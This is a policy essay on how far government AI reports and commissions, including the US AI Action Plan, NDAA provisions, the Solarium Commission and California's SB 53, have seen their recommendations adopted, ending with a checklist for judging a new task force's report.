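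Congress has kept adding AI provisions to the annual defence authorization act, one of the few bills it reliably passes. The 2026 act had nearly two dozen (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The year before, Congress wrote the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law, as Lawfare noted. These provisions mostly concern the government's own use and protection of AI. They have done much less about the civilian subjects that filled most of both reports, such as education, copyright and health care.

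### The AI Action Plan

The White House wrote the AI Action Plan, so it could adopt the plan's advice immediately. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three related executive orders covering data-centre permits, AI exports and political bias in the models that agencies buy. How much the agencies have done since is therefore a better measure of the plan's effect than the number of recommendations adopted.

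The fullest public audit is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute broadly sympathetic to the plan. It covers the period to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The total number of recommendations depends on how people divide the plan's paragraphs. GovCIO's *One Year Later* puts it at "more than 90". A recommendation counts as "completed" once the administration has produced the recommended public document or programme, even if it has had no results yet. The 33 that nobody can verify may include classified work, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures.

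The most progress came on tasks that one department could complete by issuing something. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, negotiated deals that make it easier for agencies to get commercial AI. But GAO found that four large buyers of AI, including the GSA, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. As a result, they may be buying AI faster without making better purchases.

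Recommendations that depended on other people went more slowly. Commerce received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not named any winners by late August. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for grid upgrades, but no new transmission capacity has resulted yet. The government has also not created the financial market the plan called for, in which researchers and start-ups could buy computing power at short notice or in advance, as other companies buy electricity. Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements in August to build financing platforms, but these would help pay for computing infrastructure, not create that market.

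Biosecurity measures had made less progress. The plan called for an enforceable requirement that federally funded laboratories order DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. A screening framework written under Biden's executive order still applied to federally funded life-sciences research, so one more piece of that order had survived. The Wilson Center found neither a stricter replacement nor the promised system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers.

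The Pentagon said in June that more than 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI tools. That is evidence that staff can access the tools and want to try them, but showing that their work improved would require a comparison with similar offices that lack the tools.

*One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, by Whitford and Dress (2026), reports that the White House has also departed from its own plan in how it handles security weaknesses in AI. The audit stops in August, so it doesn't cover November's tightening of the rules on China's access to advanced chips, which fits the plan's call for stronger export controls.

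Outside groups have struggled to track what became of these plans. Stanford's line-by-line tracker of Biden's order last updated its entries in June 2024, seven months before the order was revoked, according to a notice on the Stanford HAI spreadsheet. Georgetown University's tracker for the Action Plan, run by CSET (2025), was last updated in November 2025. The Wilson Center suggests that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. The UK government already publishes an action-by-action dashboard for its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

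### Whether the report made the difference

A policy that matches a report's recommendation may have come from somewhere else. Reports tend to endorse ideas that are already popular, and politicians like to cite reports to support what they had decided to do anyway.

A report can't have started work that was under way before it was published, though it may have helped keep that work going. The Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan called for using federal land that way. The House Science Committee had approved its AI bills before the House task force reported.

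Matching text is better evidence of influence. If a law repeats a report's unusual wording, or an arbitrary number such as 10²⁶, its drafters almost certainly worked from that source or from something that copied it. The evidence of influence is therefore stronger for NSCAI than for the other four. Matching text still doesn't prove that Congress would have done nothing otherwise. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who sponsored many of the commission's proposals in the House, were the members who had created it, according to Vote Smart. They already wanted the Pentagon to use more AI before the commission existed, and might have written similar amendments without it. The commission probably made those amendments more numerous, more detailed and easier for colleagues to accept.

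When a law matches a report's recommendation, other people may also have caused that result. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, on how the Pentagon assesses AI models, closely reflects a priority in the Action Plan. It was also a priority of Apollo, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and had published its own recommendations earlier that year. Only the drafters can say whether they followed the White House, Apollo, both or neither. The Take It Down Act is easier to judge. It would very likely have passed even if neither congressional report had mentioned the subject, because victims had campaigned for it, senators from both parties sponsored it and Melania Trump lobbied for it.

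The NAIRR is the hardest case, because all five efforts supported it in some form. Stanford academics proposed a national research cloud in 2019. NSCAI recommended the idea in 2020, and that December Congress ordered a study of it in the defence act. Biden's order told the National Science Foundation to start the pilot, both congressional reports backed it and Trump's plan built on it. By August 2026 the NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams. The early advocates probably deserve most of the credit for its existence. The later ones may have made it look bipartisan enough to survive a change of president, which the reporting duty did not.

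The most convincing sign that a report influenced an agency is that the agency read it and then did something it had previously refused to do. The report is a much weaker explanation if the agency was already keen to act. Section 247 provided some of the evidence needed to test for this by requiring the Pentagon to separate what it would newly do from what it claimed to be doing already. Officials have a reason to overstate what they were already doing, since it makes them look far-sighted, so the dates of budgets and contracts are a useful check on what they say.

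The Force could make its influence easier to judge by recording, on the day it reports, which of its proposals are already under way and how likely the others are to be adopted without the report. Suppose it makes 30 recommendations and independent forecasters expect 12 to become policy anyway. If 20 do, the best first estimate is that the report led to eight. That could be too high, because a serious AI accident in the meantime might have led the government to adopt several of them without the report.

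## What makes a recommendation likely to be carried out

Political scientists have traced what happened to the advice of dozens of American commissions, most thoroughly in national security. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* examines all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He included only temporary advisory panels with at least one private citizen, which excluded groups made up entirely of officials.

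To measure influence, Tama checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply, reports a median score of 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

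Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, found that commissions had more influence when a disaster or scandal had prompted their creation, because the public then wanted change. Those created by the executive branch did better than those created by Congress, partly because presidents appoint members faster. A narrow mandate also helped, since members with fewer subjects to argue about can agree more easily. Tama also tested whether panels with more expertise had more influence, and concluded that political credibility usually mattered more.

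Tama partly attributes these results to bipartisan membership, though it was not one of his three main hypotheses. He argues that legislators from both parties can safely support a proposal once a politically mixed panel has endorsed it unanimously. But unanimity can't be enough by itself, because more than two-thirds of the panels he studied were unanimous, as Tama (2011) reports in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, and far fewer had much influence. In four survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2017) found that people approved of a president's action about equally whether he acted alone or delegated to a commission (*Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*), so any special credibility that bipartisan panels have probably matters mainly to politicians.

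Amy Zegart reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Spying Blind* (2007). She tracked 340 recommendations for reforming American intelligence, drawn from 12 unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001, six of them by commissions. By the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government had fully carried out only 35, or 10%, and partly carried out 30. Another 268, or 79%, had led to no action. Zegart (2007) wrote in *9/11*, a blog post about the book, that even the 35 were mostly suggestions to study the problem further.

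The two scholars disagree less than these figures suggest. Zegart counted every recommendation and asked whether agencies had carried it out, while Tama concentrated on the main ones and asked only whether the government had adopted them. Most of Zegart's studies also appeared when no crisis was forcing the government to act. If each of her 12 studies had persuaded the government to carry out its three most important proposals, the total would be 36 out of 340, almost exactly what she found, yet all 12 would look influential by Tama's measure. A sponsor can expect the government to carry out only a few of the recommendations on a long list, even when the panel is successful.

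Tama's scores are rough, because some rest on as few as two interviews and many of the people he interviewed had taken part in the commissions they rated. A terrorism commission led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. The 9/11 Commission is an exception to his findings, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Neither scholar measured the quality of the advice.

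Politicians also choose when to appoint a commission. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, which covers Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use commissions to manage blame but avoid appointing them when handing authority to experts looks too risky. If American presidents do the same, crisis commissions may look influential partly because presidents appoint them when they are already prepared to act.

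The Force has mixed prospects by Tama's criteria. A president created it after a summer of AI break-ins alarmed the public, but its mandate ranges from biosecurity to civil liberties, and it has no Democrats. It may not meet his definition of a commission, depending on whether Rice and Sacks count as members.

President Clinton's Reinventing Government initiative, which relied heavily on federal employees, may be a closer comparison. The think tank FAI considers it a success in *Presidential Reform Commissions* (2024). But officials do not always follow even their own advice. Of the 340 recommendations Zegart studied, 54 came from the FBI's 1998 strategic plan. The government fully carried out only 35 of the 340, so at least 19 of the FBI's own proposals were not fully carried out.

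### Britain, California, Canada and the Solarium Commission

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce already had money, researchers and a chair, so it did not have to persuade anyone to adopt a report. Ministers turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute survived a change of governing party in 2024, became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and later built the Zero Energy hacking test.

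Keeping a team that is already doing useful work is easier than starting one from a recommendation. The summit probably helped too, because ministers wanted something to announce by then. The weakness of this route is that a later government could close the institute without an act of Parliament, because ministers created it without one.

California went from report to law in 104 days. Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to help design a better approach. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments and finished the report on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

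The experts had not endorsed any particular bill. But Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed bill, already had another in the legislature, and in July he added transparency and incident-reporting rules that drew on their report. Newsom had asked for the advice himself, which made it awkward to reject a bill based on it. This suggests that a panel's recommendations can be carried out without a disaster to prompt action if a politician is ready to use them.

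Even so, California's legislators did not adopt everything the experts recommended. The experts had also favoured independent checks on companies' safety claims. The July version of Wiener's bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote.

In Canada's 30-day sprint, the task force members wrote up their recommendations in separate papers instead of an agreed report. The government published the papers in February 2026, along with a summary of more than 11,000 public submissions. Solomon had hoped to release the new national strategy by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

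The sprint quickly gave the minister a wide choice of ideas. But when members submit separate papers, nobody has to do the hardest work of deciding which proposals matter most and which ones conflict. A minister can find support in the papers for almost anything, and no member can easily complain that the government ignored the panel's advice.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission did well despite lacking all three of Tama's advantages. Congress created it, no single disaster prompted it, and its task was to write a strategy for all of cybersecurity. The table shows how many of its 82 original recommendations had been fully implemented each year, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025).

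| Year | Fully implemented | Share of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 22% |
| 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| 2023 | 33 | 40% |
| 2024 | 39 | 48% |
| 2025 | 29 | 35% |

By these counts, the commission got much of its advice adopted, even allowing for the generous definition of "implemented". The most likely reason is that four of its 14 members were sitting legislators, including Senator Angus King, whom CSC 2.0's *America's Cyber Resiliency in 2025* (2025) names as a co-chair. The legislators could put proposals into the annual defence authorisation act themselves. One of those proposals created the post of National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross now holds.

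Having legislators as members does not always help. President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt had 18 members, 12 of them sitting legislators. Its final plan received 11 votes, three short of the number needed to send it to Congress. Tama thinks respected former legislators would have been a better choice, because sitting ones face constant pressure from their parties.

The subject probably explains the difference. Republicans and Democrats had fought over taxes and spending for decades, but neither party had a fixed position on most cybersecurity questions. AI safety still looks more like cybersecurity in this respect, since Hawley and Blumenthal can write a bill together. If the parties take fixed positions in the new Congress, legislators will find it harder to agree on a panel's report.

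Solarium's legislators also failed when a proposal threatened their colleagues' power. They wanted each chamber to create a single committee on cybersecurity, but Ma found that Congress had "no appetite" for it.

### Writing a recommendation that someone can carry out

A usable recommendation specifies who should act, under what legal authority, by when and with what money, as well as how outsiders will know the work is complete. If any of these details is missing, a reluctant official can easily avoid carrying out the recommendation.

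In the late 1990s George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared that intelligence officers had to work at another agency before they could join the senior ranks. According to Zegart's *Spying Blind*, every agency ignored him, including the CIA, which he ran. The requirement was clear, but Tenet also needed someone to check each promotion and the power to block any that broke the rule.

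Ma's report tracks other people's recommendations, but one of its own is vague. It says that "the government should expand proven skills-based recruitment programs like CyberCorps", a federal programme that pays for students' degrees in return for a period of government work. The sentence doesn't specify which agency should act, what the expansion would cost or how large it should be, so adding even one student could count as following it.

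Here is a version that meets the standard, with invented numbers:

> By 1 September 2028, the director of the National Science Foundation should award 500 more two-year CyberCorps scholarships than in the previous year, under the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, and repeat the increase for each new class. Congress should provide $30 million for this in fiscal year 2028 and $60 million each year after that. Every January from 2031, the director of the Office of Personnel Management should publish the share of the latest graduates who started a government job within six months. The expansion succeeds if that share is at least 90%.

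Writing out the recommendation makes it easier to see problems that were not clear in the original. Each student costs $60,000 per year, and the total annual cost doubles in the second year because two classes are studying at once. The first new students would not graduate until 2030, so Congress would have to fund the programme for about three years before it knew whether it worked. More scholarships would achieve little if agencies weren't hiring, so success is measured by jobs instead of scholarships awarded. The drafters would also know whose agreement to seek before publication, starting with Kupor's at the Office of Personnel Management.

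In a much better proposal from the same list, Ma asks President Trump to issue an executive order that would let the National Cyber Director review agencies' cybersecurity budgets. The proposal specifies who should act and which legal instrument to use, and the main thing it lacks is a date.

So much detail makes agreement harder. Members who all support "stronger incident reporting" may split over whether reports should go to CAISI or the FTC. But if they don't settle that question, the departments will have the same dispute after the task force has dissolved, which may stall the proposal.

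A panel with 120 days can't specify 90 recommendations this carefully, and it probably doesn't need to. Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists do better, but journalists and legislators seldom discuss more than a handful of a commission's proposals. William Webster, who led a commission on law enforcement, told him, "We didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention". The Force could work out five proposals in full and put the rest in an appendix.

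### After the report is delivered

The best documented follow-up in this research came after a commission on intelligence about Iraq's weapons made 74 proposals in March 2005. President Bush had created the commission largely to relieve political pressure, so few people expected much from it. But he ordered agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how they would carry out each proposal, and she met with them often to press them on the proposals they resisted. The FBI's director opposed giving the Director of National Intelligence authority over the budget of a new national security service inside the bureau. Bush overruled him, and within a year the FBI had such a branch. Officials told Tama that this would not have happened without the commission.

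Trump could give the job that Townsend had to Wiles, his chief of staff, who has the authority to press Cabinet members. The Force's own leaders would be a worse choice because they would be checking their own departments.

Hearings can revive a report that the White House ignores. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a terrorist attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, to little effect. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called both men to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. Democratic committee chairs could question all four of the Force's leaders, who hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and could do so much more effectively if the report is public.

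Publishing a report also means that others can adopt its proposals after the official who first received them rejects them. Bush turned down the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group in 2006, but Barack Obama based his own plan for Iraq on them and later carried it out.

Commission members can keep pressing for their recommendations after the commission closes. The 9/11 Commission's members raised private money and went on campaigning. Solarium continued as a private project at the think tank FDD, according to CPO Magazine. By contrast, Harold Brown, who led a 1990s commission on intelligence, admitted to Tama, "We didn't make a big push". The Force's leaders will still have their government jobs after it reports, so they can push agencies without a successor body. But they can hardly campaign for a law that the President opposes, so outsiders would have to do that.

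Public tracking is most useful when it can record failure. Solarium's yearly reports showed steady progress until a reversal in 2025, which a tracker that never rechecked old successes would have missed. Solarium also has a stake in the success of its own recommendations. GAO would have no stake in the Force's, so it would be a better choice to track them.

Published dissent usually weakens a report. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated the September 2001 attacks before the 9/11 Commission did, but some members dissented harshly and the proposals attracted little support. In 2010 a majority of the commission investigating the financial crisis refused to meet its reporting deadline, according to the Hoover Institution. But members may reach unanimity by leaving out whatever they disagree about. The Force could ask members to agree on actions and let them dissent on forecasts,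 so that Bessent, for example, could call the risk of extinction exaggerated and still sign a proposal on incident reports.

Some of the Force's findings will have to be secret, especially those about unrepaired weaknesses. A classified annex can include them, but outsiders can't check whether its recommendations are carried out. Zegart had to exclude six classified reports from her count for this reason. The public version could at least give the number of secret recommendations, and the responsible official and deadline for each. The congressional intelligence committees could check the rest.

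Executive actions are the quickest to adopt and the easiest to undo. A new president could reverse them after Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, about 23 months after the report is due, and an agency head may do so even sooner. Solarium had wanted Congress to strengthen a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats and to establish it in law. The Biden administration re-established the centre, but in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that it would close. Ma reports that the closure ended monthly classified briefings for companies that run critical infrastructure. The Force is now trying to get those companies to share more with the government.

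A statute protects an agency's existence better than its budget. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, but in its 2026 budget the White House proposed cutting the agency's funding by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third. A House committee approved a cut of only 5%. For anything that must outlast the President, the Force should ask Congress for both a law and multiyear funding. If it can't get a law, a final regulation is the next best protection.

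### A checklist for the Force's report

The third and fifth questions are probably the best guide to whether a recommendation will be carried out. The first can be answered on the day the report is due.

1. Did the White House publish the report, and does the public version state how many recommendations are secret?
2. Does each claim about what AI can do name the model and the date of the test?
3. Do the five most prominent recommendations each name an official, a legal authority, a deadline, a source of money and a test of completion?
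4. How many recommendations remain after you remove those that only call for more study or describe work already under way?
5. Has the President put a named person in charge of pressing the departments, with a date for the first progress report?
6. Which recommendations need a new law, and has any Democrat in Congress agreed to sponsor one?
7. Where did the members disagree, and does the report explain what would change their minds?
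8. Which measures would still be in force if the next president opposed them?
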